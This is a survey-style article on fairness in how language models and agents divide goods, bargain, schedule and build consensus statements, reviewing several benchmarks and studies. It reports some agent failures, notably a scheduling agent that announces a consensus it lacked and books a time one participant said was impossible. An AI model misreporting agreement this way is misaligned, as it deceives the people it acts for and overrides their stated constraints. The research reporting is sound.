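The utilitarian rule gives Ana the two most valuable things, the piano and the car, because she assigns each slightly more points than Ben does. Ben gets the painting and the table. Ana's utility is then 900 and Ben's is 200. Ben's bundle is worth 57% as much to him as the car alone, so the EF1 level is 57%. If Ana gets only the piano and Ben gets the other three things, their utilities are 500 and 550, and neither envies the other. This fairer division lowers the total by less than 5%, from 1,100 to 1,050.

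Many of the Spliddit cases also have only two goods per person, since about two thirds involve three people and nearly as many involve six goods. With so few goods, luck is less likely to even out.

Claude did best of the three models. It achieved about 99% of the largest possible total with random values and 95% on the Spliddit cases. In both, its divisions were fairer than those of the utilitarian rule, which gives each good to whoever values it most. With random values in the larger groups, GPT-4o and Gemini achieved smaller totals than the utilitarian rule, even though GPT-4o was only about as fair and Gemini was less fair. This suggests that they made mistakes rather than trading fairness against total benefit.

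### A harder trade-off

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested the same three models on values designed to make fairness and total benefit conflict. Each good had a market value, and people's individual values varied around it. Some people also had more points than others. In the standard case, with five people and 15 goods, one person might give the goods an average of 30 points and another 70. The table below compares the models' average results with those of the Nash rule.

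| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Nash rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit, as a share of the maximum | 92% | **94%** | **94%** | 86% |
| EF1 level | 35% | 36% | 17% | **100%** |
| Maximin share level | 33% | 35% | 18% | **99%** |

The last row shows how much of their maximin share the least satisfied person got. When told only to be fair, the models raised the total by 6 to 8 percentage points over the Nash rule but left someone with a bundle worth roughly a third of what EF1 requires, or a sixth in Gemini's case.

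When Cookson and colleagues made people's points more unequal, the models' EF1 levels fell quickly while their totals stayed high. Under the Nash rule, EF1 levels stayed high while totals fell. Whether the models were wrong depends partly on whether people with more points really benefit more, which EF1 doesn't measure. The prompt for the earlier tests didn't settle this, because it described the points as each person's "subjective value" for an object.

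These results could also arise if the models simply hand out goods one at a time to people who value them highly, without weighing fairness against the total. Hosseini and Khanna found that the models they tested often explained their divisions this way. This procedure tends to produce a large total whether or not the model is aiming for one. Two findings from Cookson and colleagues fit this account. When they listed everyone's values for a good on the same line, which makes it easy to see who values it most, Claude and Gemini achieved larger totals and lower EF1 levels. When there were exactly as many goods as people, the models were much more likely to give everyone the same number of goods, even if this lowered the total somewhat. With twice as many goods as people, their fairness dropped steeply.

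A division can satisfy EF1 and still have a large total. *FAIRFORMER* (2026) describes neural networks that are trained only to divide goods and are not language models. On that study's own test cases, their divisions satisfied EF1 and achieved about 96% of the largest total. Even turn-taking, in which people pick their favourite remaining good in a fixed order, achieved 92%. Turn-taking always satisfies EF1 because, if we ignore the first good an earlier picker took, each of that person's other goods was still available when the later picker made the choice just before it. The test cases differ from those of Cookson and colleagues, on which the Nash rule gave up 14% of the total, so these figures don't show what the language models could have achieved on Cookson and colleagues' cases.

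### Why the divisions got worse in larger groups

Cookson and colleagues varied group size from two to eight people in the earlier tests and from two to ten in the later ones. In both sets of tests, the models' divisions became less fair as groups grew. The other studies can't show an effect of group size because Shi and colleagues always had 12 workers, Han and colleagues always had four people, and Hosseini and Khanna used a fixed set of small problems.

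The Nash rule and turn-taking both satisfy EF1 for groups of any size, so fair divisions were still possible in the larger groups, where the models did worse. We can't conclude the same from the travel benchmark, because nobody knows how fair the best possible itinerary was.

In the later tests, dividing goods fairly by the Nash rule did achieve a smaller share of the largest possible total as the number of people rose. Cookson and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include someone with far fewer points than another member, and giving goods to that person lowers the total. They suggest that the models responded by keeping the total high and letting fairness fall.

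The EF1 level would probably have fallen anyway, because it depends on the worst comparison in the group, and a larger group has many more comparisons.

The task also became harder to carry out because the number of goods grew with the number of people. A model had 20 values to consider for a pair in the earlier tests and 320 for a group of eight. If it couldn't write down intermediate steps, it had to consider them all at once. In the tests with restaurant-style ratings, Phi-4 also made many more mistakes when it had hundreds of numbers to combine.

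Changing the stated goal helps distinguish these explanations. In the later tests, giving the models a definition of EF1 made their divisions fairer, but the divisions still became less fair as people's points became more unequal. Cookson and colleagues then presented the same task as a mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or the allocation of goods. GPT-4o's and Gemini's EF1 levels no longer fell as points became more unequal, though Claude's did. This suggests that the ordinary wording had led GPT-4o and Gemini to favour people with more points, and that they could avoid doing so. As groups grew, however, results worsened at about the same rate under every prompt. The decline with group size therefore seems to come more from the difficulty of the task than from a preference for large totals.

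Cookson and colleagues recommend the mathematical wording for anyone who wants a particular standard of fairness, since it keeps a model from mixing that standard with other ideas of fairness. But in their earlier tests with random values, asking for EF1 by name and definition made only GPT-4o's divisions fairer, and it substantially reduced the total. Changing the story from people and objects to siblings and heirlooms, or to teams and machines, made hardly any difference in either set of tests.

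All three models date from 2024, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. Hosseini and Khanna independently found a similar lack of concern for equality, but they tested models of the same generation, so their result isn't evidence about current ones. Newer models have applied the utilitarian and maximin rules perfectly to small tables of ratings, and an agent that can run code could quickly compute a turn-taking division for ten people. It might still not do so if a user asks only for something "fair". Real cases provide little evidence about large groups, because only about 2% of those from Spliddit involved five or more people.

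### What people choose and what models choose

Hosseini and Khanna compared four models with people who had answered a questionnaire that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe published in 2007. The questionnaire contained ten small problems about dividing goods, and some of the problems also involved money. Each model answered each problem 100 times. The table shows how often the answers had certain properties, and an answer can have more than one.

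| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap between best-off and worst-off | **30.7%** | 8.5% | 7.7% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Nobody envies anybody | 43.8% | 40.9% | **51.1%** | 25.8% | 38.6% |
| Worst-off person does as well as possible | **34.4%** | 33.3% | 24.1% | 13.6% | 14.4% |
| Largest total | 12.4% | 24.3% | 17.0% | **36.2%** | 16.8% |

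The models differed most from people on equality. People proposed the most equal division about four times as often as the models did. On envy-freeness, two of the models were close to people, and Claude exceeded people. GPT-4o also protected the worst-off person almost as often as people did.

One of the problems shows what the models missed. Three people divide three goods and 5 units of money, and value the goods as follows:

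| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the three people take goods 1, 2 and 3 in that order, they have 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. About 55% of human participants proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did.

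The equal division causes envy, because the third person would rather have good 1. The only way to prevent envy without wasting anything is to give the third person the money, which results in utilities of 45, 40 and 50. About 13% of people chose this division. Gemini chose it in 4% of its answers, and the other models never did. The division with the largest total utility gives the third person goods 1 and 3 and leaves the first person with at most the 5 units of money. Its total is 140, only 5 more than the equal division's. People chose it 5% of the time, and the models chose it between 6% and 16% of the time.

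In this problem, most of the divisions that GPT-4o, Claude and Llama chose did not achieve the largest total, equality or freedom from envy, though nobody could have gained without somebody else losing. The models had therefore not usually sacrificed equality for the largest total.

The percentages for different properties are only loosely comparable. One of the ten problems has 28 envy-free divisions but only one perfectly equal division, so a planner who tries a few sensible-looking divisions is much more likely to find an envy-free one. The comparison between people and models is sounder because both faced the same problems, though people in other cultures might have answered the questionnaire differently.

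### Recognising a fair division and producing one

Two of the models seemed to have quite different values when Hosseini and Khanna asked them to pick the fairest of four or five ready-made divisions instead of producing their own. In a problem with exactly one perfectly equal division, GPT-4o had produced that division once in 100 attempts and Claude never had. When it was on a menu, both picked it more than 80% of the time, even though it had no other attractive property and the menu included envy-free and more efficient options. GPT-4o picked the equal division in more than 60% of its answers to each of five problems. When every option was unequal, both models usually picked the least unequal. Llama and Gemini hardly ever picked the equal division, even from a menu.

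The unequal divisions by GPT-4o and Claude don't show that the models were indifferent to inequality, because a model has to search for an equal division, and giving goods one at a time to people who want them seldom produces one. Hosseini and Khanna also found plain errors in the models' explanations, such as comparing numbers incorrectly and misusing the definitions of fairness.

Telling a model what to value did little to close this gap. When the prompt described the model as somebody who cares about equality, GPT-4o produced equal divisions about 17% of the time and the other models almost never did. Descriptions that favoured envy-freeness or the worst-off person worked better for GPT-4o and Claude, but still failed in more than half of their answers. A worked example that listed the possible fair and efficient divisions helped these two models in only some problems. Telling the models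 which options people had preferred changed every model's most frequent choice from the menu.

An agent may therefore look fairer when it picks from a short list than when it writes a plan itself. Claude Sonnet 5 often chose the maximin option in the audit with two users and five options, but it might not protect the worst-off traveller when writing an itinerary for six people. The number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of people and activities, so the gap between recognising a fair outcome and producing one could widen in larger groups. Hosseini and Khanna didn't test this, because their problems were all small.

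### Judging one's own share

Han and colleagues asked each model to play one of the four pirates with the treasure and judge the division from that role. The models answered the same questions, in the same order, as 150 people had. The newest model was GPT-5.6 Terra.

When every bundle was visible, most models, especially those with advanced reasoning, accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did and accepted divisions that met any other standard less often. People accepted about half of the shares that met only a weaker standard, such as EF1 or the maximin share, while the advanced reasoning models accepted almost none. People and models ranked the standards in roughly the same order, with envy-freeness first and proportionality second.

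Seeing what the others had received affected people and the strongest models differently. Han and colleagues compared shares that were proportional or met one of two weaker standards. People found 80% of them acceptable when they saw only their own bundle and 86% when they saw everybody's. GPT-5.6 Terra's acceptance rate fell from 33% to 19%, because with full information it often saw a bundle it would have preferred. The rate for Phi-4, a much smaller model, rose from 36% to 69%.

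The question also influenced which standard the models used. Han and colleagues used a model to classify the arguments in three other models' written reasoning. When the models saw only their own bundle, they mostly checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the treasure. When they saw all the bundles and how much the other pirates valued them, and were asked whether their own share was acceptable, they mostly checked for envy. When asked whether they wanted to swap bundles, they usually considered only how much they would gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" made them stricter. Neither changing the pirates to siblings, competitors or refugees nor telling the models that they were generous or selfish had a consistent effect.

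When a swap would have benefited both pirates, the models made it more than 80% of the time, while people made it less than half the time. But a substantial share of people agreed to swaps that helped someone else and left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

These judgements and the divisions that Cookson and colleagues collected come from different models in different roles, so they don't prove that a model which rejects an envious share would avoid creating one. They do show that a model can be strict about its own share and still have little willingness to give anything up for others. Goods that can't be split often have no envy-free division, and Han and colleagues warn that an agent this strict may reject agreements that the person it represents would have accepted.

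## Experiments in which several agents bargain or deliberate

If Ana, Ben and Carla each had an agent, Carla's agent could object as soon as somebody proposed the mountains. She might do better than with a single planner that overlooked her message, or worse if her agent gave in too easily or never mentioned how little she would enjoy the trip. In the experiments so far, debate sometimes seems to moderate an unfair proposal, but agents acting for different people still reach lopsided deals, and their attempts at equality can be wasteful.

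### Lopsided deals

In AgenticPay, the test environment of *From Chats to Markets*, agents buy and sell goods, taxi rides, food deliveries and flat rentals. They negotiate a price and other terms, such as the delivery time or the length of a lease, and each agent knows only its own side's valuations. The price only moves money between the two sides, but the other terms can create benefit. If delivery a day sooner is worth $8 to the buyer and costs the seller $3, agreeing to it creates $5 of benefit, and the price determines how the two sides split it.

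Five models each played both buyer and seller in 160 tasks. The next table gives average benefits over all tasks, as percentages of the largest possible joint benefit. A task without a valid deal counts as zero. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how much of the joint benefit went to the side that did worse.

| | Ran out of time | Joint benefit | Worse-off side's benefit | Worse-off side's share |
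|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | **0.6%** | **54%** | **14.8%** | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 43% | 12.6% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 41% | 11.9% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 35% | 8.3% | 24% |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 29% | 8.5% | 29% |

An equal split would give 50% in the last column, but one side typically got two and a half to three times as much as the other. The stronger models created much more joint benefit but didn't divide it more evenly. In the travel benchmark, average utility also varied far more between models than fairness did.

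Gemini's agents almost always finished in time, and their agreements achieved 67% of the possible joint benefit on average. The average over all tasks was only 54%, probably because agents often accepted contracts that left the person they represented worse off than no deal, which the benchmark treats as a failure.

*From Chats to Markets* also counts the deals that were both efficient and fair. To qualify, the two sides together must get at least 95% of the possible benefit, and the product of their shares must be at least 0.20. The fairness test is not strict, since a 72:28 split of the whole benefit passes. No model met both conditions in more than 8.9% of its agreements. Many of the efficient deals were lopsided. Claude reached at least 95% of the possible benefit in 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% of its agreements also passed the fairness test. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5%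 and 8.1%.

These counts don't show the opposite failure, a deal that is even but wasteful. If each side gets 40% of the possible benefit, the product is 0.16, so the deal fails the fairness test even though the two sides did equally well.

The agents weren't instructed to split the benefit evenly either. The buyer's agent was told to look for a good deal and the seller's agent to maximise profit "while being reasonable", so an agent that won most of the benefit for its own side was doing its job. The wasted benefit is harder to justify, because both sides could have had more.

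### Equal portions that nobody can use

Suppose Ana needs four planks to build a shed, Ben needs four stones to build a wall, and they share four planks and four stones. If each takes two planks and two stones, neither can build anything. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, gave pairs of agents problems of this kind. Each agent had private projects that needed different mixes of materials. The two could send each other up to five messages, and then each requested materials without seeing the other's request. If together they requested more of any material than there was, both got nothing. Each game had four such rounds.

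Yao and colleagues ran 720 games, with agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every combination. They kept only problems that each model could solve alone with full information, so the difficulty was in reaching the solution together.

Both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared material in 12.5% of rounds, and in 48.8% of those rounds the pair missed the best joint result. Yao and colleagues call this equal splitting "perfunctory fairness", a shortcut that spares agents from finding out what each of them needs. Equal splits missed the best joint result about as often as the agents' other choices did, since the published results for each pairing imply a miss rate of about 48% across all rounds. "Equal" here refers to the quantity of materials, not to the benefit each agent could get by building with them.

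When Yao and colleagues showed both agents each other's projects from the start, wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds. They ran this test with only one pairing, Qwen and GPT-5 mini. The pair still didn't reach the best joint result more often (50%, compared with 53% before). The agents settled on a plan early and became twice as likely to repeat a poor one. They also broke their agreements about as often as before.

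Over the four rounds, two agents with conflicting projects could also have taken turns getting the higher reward. Yao and colleagues designed the problems so that the best joint result could favour either agent, so taking turns would not have lowered the total and would have divided it fairly evenly by the end. The agents rarely did this. In games that kept the same projects throughout, the agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time, and alternation lasted all four rounds in 2.2% of cases. Some of the games had compatible projects and gave no reason to alternate, but the rates are low even allowing for that.

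### Keeping quiet about costs

Agents can also divide burdens. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five agents with private calendars had to arrange five meetings, one after another, with three participants each. Fitting in a meeting often meant moving an errand or an earlier meeting, which counted as a burden on the person whose calendar changed. Zou and colleagues compared each person's burden with what it would have been under the least burdensome schedule possible. They then scored how far each person's extra burden differed from the average in the game, so a lower score means the extra burden was shared more evenly.

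When every move cost the same, the seven models scored between 0.40 and 0.62. When some moves cost up to three times as much as others, scores ranged from 0.63 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.38 for GPT-5.4 Mini. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents proposed times and stated their availability as readily as the others, but they mentioned their own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models. Saying little about costs seems to have hurt the people they represented, whose extra cost averaged 1.49, while no other model's average exceeded 0.59.

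That is a correlation in one model, which may just be bad at scheduling. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less about its users' calendars overall and still had the most even burdens, so Zou and colleagues attribute uneven burdens to the kind of information withheld, not to privacy itself. Results from simple programs with fixed rules give this explanation some support. A program that sent every participant's costs to the organiser scheduled all the meetings and scored 0.67 for evenness, while a privacy-preserving one scheduled fewer than half and scored 1.87.

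### A debate about patients

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two agents debated how to share intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and operating slots among eight invented patients. One agent could consult documents about an ethical theory. The other either had no guidance or was told to discriminate by characteristics such as age, race and social class. After three rounds, each agent submitted a final allocation. The experiment included 600 debates and used two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

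Chaki and colleagues calculated the share of each patient's clinical needs for which the patient received something. The next table shows this share for the worst-off patient.

| Theory given to the guided agent | Guided agent, against a neutral one | Neutral agent | Guided agent, against a discriminating one | Discriminating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 50% | 42% | 46% | 23% |
| Egalitarian | 67% | 57% | 62% | 28% |
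| Rawlsian | 67% | 37% | 59% | 6% |
| Prioritarian | **74%** | **66%** | **71%** | **50%** |
| Care ethics | 70% | 53% | 62% | 19% |

The debate appears to have influenced the discriminating agent. Its instructions were the same in every row, yet the worst-off patient's share in its final allocation ranged from 6% to 50%, depending on the opponent's theory. The influence went both ways, since the guided agent always left the worst-off patient with less against a discriminating opponent than against a neutral one.

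Prioritarian documents produced a higher minimum than documents about Rawls, even though Rawls's principle is the one that protects the worst-off. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards prioritarianism. Alternatively, the models may have followed the documents loosely and planned imperfectly, so that a different set of documents could have raised the minimum by accident.

Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness emerges from the exchange, and that the joint final allocation can meet standards neither agent would have reached alone. Their scores don't establish this, because each agent submitted its own allocation and nobody merged the two. The table therefore compares two separate proposals and includes no joint allocation.

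Chaki and colleagues also call the agents' failure to converge fully on a fair outcome "a structural consequence of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem". But the theorem applies only to rules based on rankings, and they judged allocations by sums and minimums of utilities, which they treated as comparable between patients. Even with rankings, the theorem wouldn't prevent two agents from agreeing on a fair allocation for eight particular patients.

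The experiment's design provides simpler explanations. In half of the debates one agent had instructions to discriminate, and in all of them the agents had only three rounds and could finish without agreeing. There is also a real limit, unrelated to Arrow's theorem. Chaki and colleagues prove, using a cake shared among six people, that different ethical theories can favour different allocations, in which case no allocation is best by every theory. A single agent dividing the cake would face the same conflict.

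### Groups of agents and the greater good

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested how discussion changes moral judgements. Each model first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable an action was. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds, tried to reach a shared judgement and rated the action again. The dilemmas included cases in which somebody could save five people by pushing one other person to their death. The six models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ.

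Groups rated such actions as more acceptable than single models did. For "personal" dilemmas, in which the agent would do the harm directly, the estimated shift was 0.594 on a log-odds scale. If half of a model's ratings were 5 or higher when it answered alone, a shift of that size would raise the proportion to about 64%. Estimates for individual models ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, whose shift was statistically significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3, which would raise the same proportion to 84%. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a danger by flipping a switch.

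The dilemmas don't test whether agents who confer will also accept a more unequal division of benefits. Count a life as 1 and a death as 0. Pushing one person gives utilities of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and refusing gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Pushing has the larger total. Maximin ranks the two options equally, because somebody dies either way, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of pushing. Pushing also gives the more equal distribution by the Gini coefficient. People hesitate because of the rule against killing somebody as a means of saving others, and a holiday plan that neglects Carla doesn't break that rule.

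A separate questionnaire divides utilitarian attitudes into impartial concern for everyone and willingness to cause harm for a greater good. Willingness to cause harm rose in five of the six models after discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues report that impartial concern rose when they pooled the models, but their results for individual models show no significant increases and three significant decreases.

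Experiments with people also suggest treating total benefit and fair sharing as separate questions. Keshmirian and colleagues cite several in which human groups became more willing to sacrifice one person for many. They also cite a study by Ayumi Ueshima and colleagues in which discussing how to allocate limited resources shifted people's decisions in favour of the least well-off.

### Whether more agents make a difference

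In the moral discussions, pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly, so the change came with having any discussion at all. In AgenticPay, when more buyers or sellers joined, the benchmark's overall score, which rewards large and evenly shared gains, fell on average from 36.4 to 30.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 and Claude lost less than two points, but InternVL3 lost 11.5.

*From Chats to Markets* also reports the separate components for Gemini. Joint benefit fell from 58% to 52% of the maximum and the worse-off side's benefit from 17% to 14%, so the worse-off side's share of the joint benefit fell only from 30% to 27%. Most of the decline came from the smaller joint benefit. These scores cover only the buyer and seller who sign a contract. If three people compete for one flat, the two who don't get it don't affect the fairness score.

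Yang and colleagues had a single agent arrange meetings for between two and 20 simulated people. Larger groups had fewer successful meetings and needed more rounds of conversation. The study measured whether a meeting suited everyone required to attend, not how the inconvenience was shared, but one transcript shows how a minority can lose out. An agent using Llama 3 70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to six people. Four accepted, one asked for a later time, and one explained that system maintenance made 10:30 impossible. The agent announced a consensus and booked 10:30 anyway. Llama 3 is an old model, and the strongest model in the same tests succeeded in 80% of cases.

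In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied much larger populations. Two randomly selected agents each choose one of two words, such as "husband" and "wife". Both gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Almost every population eventually settles on one word. To simulate thousands of agents, Flint and colleagues calculated how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, and used those probabilities in place of the models.

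As populations grew, they settled on one particular word more and more often, but not at a steady rate. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically always with 1,000. The size beyond which the result became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Interaction could even reverse a preference, as when Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" on its own but tended to settle on "gay" in populations of six or more.

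In a small population, a few early coincidences can fill most agents' memories with the same word, so either word can win. In a large one these accidents largely cancel out, and the result depends on how the model responds to its memories. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large population with the equation

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

where *x*ₖ is the fraction of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The equation contains no randomness, so the starting point determines which word wins. Often a population that already agreed on the other word would stay there, but one that starts with empty memories moves away from it.

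This experiment measured conventions, not shares of benefit, and both agents in an encounter always received the same points. Agents that bargain repeatedly might also settle on a convention about who gives way, which could favour some people over others, but Flint and colleagues didn't test this. Their critical sizes also count agents, whereas the travel benchmark had one agent and a growing number of travellers, so they can't explain why the benchmark's fairness score was lower for groups of six than for groups of two.

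### Agents acting for real people

The experiments described so far in this section used simulated buyers, patients and calendar owners, so the outcomes affected no real people.

In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an online experiment closer to real use, 243 people bargained in groups of three and could use an AI system as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. The system's proposals created more joint benefit than the proposals people wrote themselves. Participants with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and so lost much of this advantage. There was suggestive evidence that individual gains were larger with delegation. But the experiment was still a game, and gains in joint or average benefit can go mostly to one member of a group.

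Groups can also reach similar totals through different behaviour. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people made concessions out of fairness, whereas LLM agents bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Replacing people with agents could therefore change who makes concessions, even if the group's total benefit stays the same.

Less capable agents may also lose out when they negotiate with more capable ones, according to early evidence cited in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), including work by Anthropic and by Imas and colleagues. Outcomes might differ even between equally capable agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes an experiment with human participants in which Imas and colleagues found that the results of delegated bargaining still varied substantially with the person the agent represented.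 If Ana can afford a better agent than Carla, or is better at telling it what she wants, giving everyone an agent could leave Carla further behind.

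## Tests of methods meant to make outcomes fairer

Telling an agent to be fair is the simplest remedy, but it has had limited success. In the town with 12 workers, even a mayor that was promised a reward for equality divided tasks less evenly than random assignment does. Researchers have therefore tried larger changes, such as letting a program decide or training the agent towards a different goal.

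### Letting a program make the trade-off

It makes sense to combine a language model, which can talk to people, with ordinary software, which can apply an aggregation rule without mistakes. Suppose six friends want to go on two outings together and have four to choose from. The agent privately asks each friend to score all four outings from 0 to 5, then shows them the scores it recorded so they can correct any errors.

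| | Concert | Football match | Boat trip | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Dana | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Eve | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Finn | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

A program then adds up each person's scores for every possible pair of outings.

| | Sum | Lowest utility | Product | Finn's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert and football | **46** | 1 | 58,320 | 1 |
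| Concert and boat trip | 42 | 4 | **100,352** | 4 |
| Football and boat trip | 40 | 3 | 65,856 | 3 |
| Concert and museum | 38 | **6** | 63,504 | 6 |
| Football and museum | 36 | 5 | 44,100 | 5 |
| Boat trip and museum | 32 | 4 | 19,200 | 8 |

The utilitarian rule selects the concert and the football match, which leaves Finn with 1 point out of 10. The Nash rule replaces the football match with the boat trip, which lowers the total by 9%. Maximin replaces the football match with the museum, which lowers the total by 17%. If a score of 4 or 5 counts as approval, proportional approval voting also selects the concert and the football match, because three of the six friends would have to agree on an outing to be entitled to one of the two. The group still has to choose a rule, and the models in Du's audit seldom offered users that choice unless told to.

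The result also depends on accurate scores. Suppose the agent doesn't ask Finn about the concert and the football match, and fills the gaps with his friends' average scores, 4.6 and 4.4. All three rules in the table then select those two outings, even though the agent has data showing that Finn loves museums. To protect him, the agent also has to find out which outings he dislikes.

Counting missing scores as zero would work better here, because the Nash rule and leximin would then make the same choices as with Finn's real scores. But zeros would also give extra protection to anyone who doesn't answer, whatever they really think. People can also exploit the rules deliberately. If Ana gives the museum 0 and everything else 3, maximin selects the concert and the boat trip. Ana's real utility rises from 6 to 8, and Finn's falls from 6 to 4.

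As the travel benchmark showed, agents often leave gaps like these in large groups. They also get few compromises, and a program can't evaluate a compromise that nobody has proposed.

Adding a vote doesn't necessarily protect people like Finn. For the six friends, a Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, selects the concert and the football match. *Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) describes a system in which a model proposes plans, simulated stakeholders rank them, and a Borda count helps decide which plans to develop further. On 30 invented problems, the system averaged 29.4 points out of 50, and it scored 2.4 points lower when simple averaging replaced the Borda count. But the points were for qualities such as completeness, feasibility and clarity, not for how evenly the plans shared benefits.

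A model can also help design the rule itself. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) applies this to votes on which public projects to fund from a limited budget. One of the resulting rules ranks projects by

√(*a*/*n*) / (1 + *c*/*b*)

where *a* of the *n* voters approve the project, *c* is its cost and *b* is the budget. In tests, the model-written rules produced more total utility than established proportional rules and were about as fair, including in larger cases with more voters. This is an encouraging result, but it isn't a guarantee. If all projects cost the same, the formula ranks them by number of approvals, so it works like approval voting. It would fill all four slots with museums for the group of four museum lovers and two beach lovers.

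### When a model also writes the options

The six friends had a ready-made list of options, but when people answer an open question in their own words, someone has to write the options first. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to do this, aiming for a short list of statements that represents a population's opinions in proportion to how common they are. The model predicts how well a statement represents a given person and writes new statements that suit a given set of people. An algorithm determines which requests to send to the model and whom each statement represents.

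With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The algorithm first requests the statement whose 20th most satisfied reader is as satisfied as possible. It assigns the 20 most satisfied people to that statement, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the other 80.

If the model performs both tasks perfectly, the list satisfies balanced justified representation. This means that there is no group of 20 people who are all below some level of satisfaction with the statements that represent them but would all reach that level with one other statement. If such a group existed, all 20 would still have been available when the algorithm set aside the first of them, so it could have obtained a statement that satisfied 20 people at that level. The algorithm always takes the best statement by this measure, so everyone it set aside in that round must have reached the level,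 including the group's first member, which contradicts the assumption that all 20 were below it.

Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. The process turned the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements. The researchers then matched the statements to equal-sized blocs in a new sample of 100 people. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The participants were real people, unlike the simulated travellers and patients in most experiments on agents.

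Language models sometimes mispredict opinions, though, and the original guarantee then fails. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, prove a version that weakens gradually as errors grow. Under this version, a group has a valid complaint only if it exceeds the usual size threshold by some factor and another statement would improve its members' representation by more than some margin. The factor and margin depend on how inaccurate the model is, but the algorithm doesn't require a measure of that inaccuracy in advance. With GPT-4o as the model, the new method beat four alternatives on satisfaction and proportionality in four tests based on drug reviews and a public consultation.

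Such a list can include statements that contradict each other, but a travel party needs one itinerary. When six people can choose only one option, a group deserves representation only if it includes all six, so the guarantee hardly restricts the choice. The algorithm would still prompt the model for the itinerary that is best for the worst-off person, but the result would depend on how well the model did this.

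### Building a statement one token at a time

Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, criticise generative social choice for this reliance on the model. When a prompt asks for the text that best satisfies everyone, nobody can inspect how the model makes the trade-offs. They make the same objection to the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that drafts several statements and then uses a voting procedure to pick one, because even a fair procedure can only choose among the statements the model wrote.

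Blair and Larson's alternative applies a fairness objective while the text is being written. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each person is represented by a model with that person's opinion in its prompt, and the probability this model gives to a possible next token measures how well the token suits the person. A search program then looks for the statement whose lowest score from any person's model is as high as possible, which is the maximin rule. One version, beam search, keeps the four most promising unfinished statements at each step and extends all of them.

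Blair and Larson prove a guarantee only for a different version, which draws a statement at random. It chooses the probabilities that maximise the Nash product of people's expected utilities. The resulting lottery *p* is in the "ex-ante core", which means that there is no coalition *S* and alternative lottery *p*′ for which

(|*S*|/*n*) · *U*ᵢ(*p*′) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*)

for every member *i* of *S*, with a strict inequality for at least one of them. In other words, no coalition could do better with just its proportional share of the probability.

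For example, suppose five people want statement A, one wants statement B, and each benefits only from the statement they want. The Nash lottery picks B with a probability of one in six. Always picking A would violate the guarantee, because the sixth person could do better by putting a one-sixth share of the probability on B. The guaranteed chance is one in two when two people want different statements, and it shrinks as the majority grows. The guarantee also covers only the probabilities before the draw, so the sixth person will usually end up with nothing.

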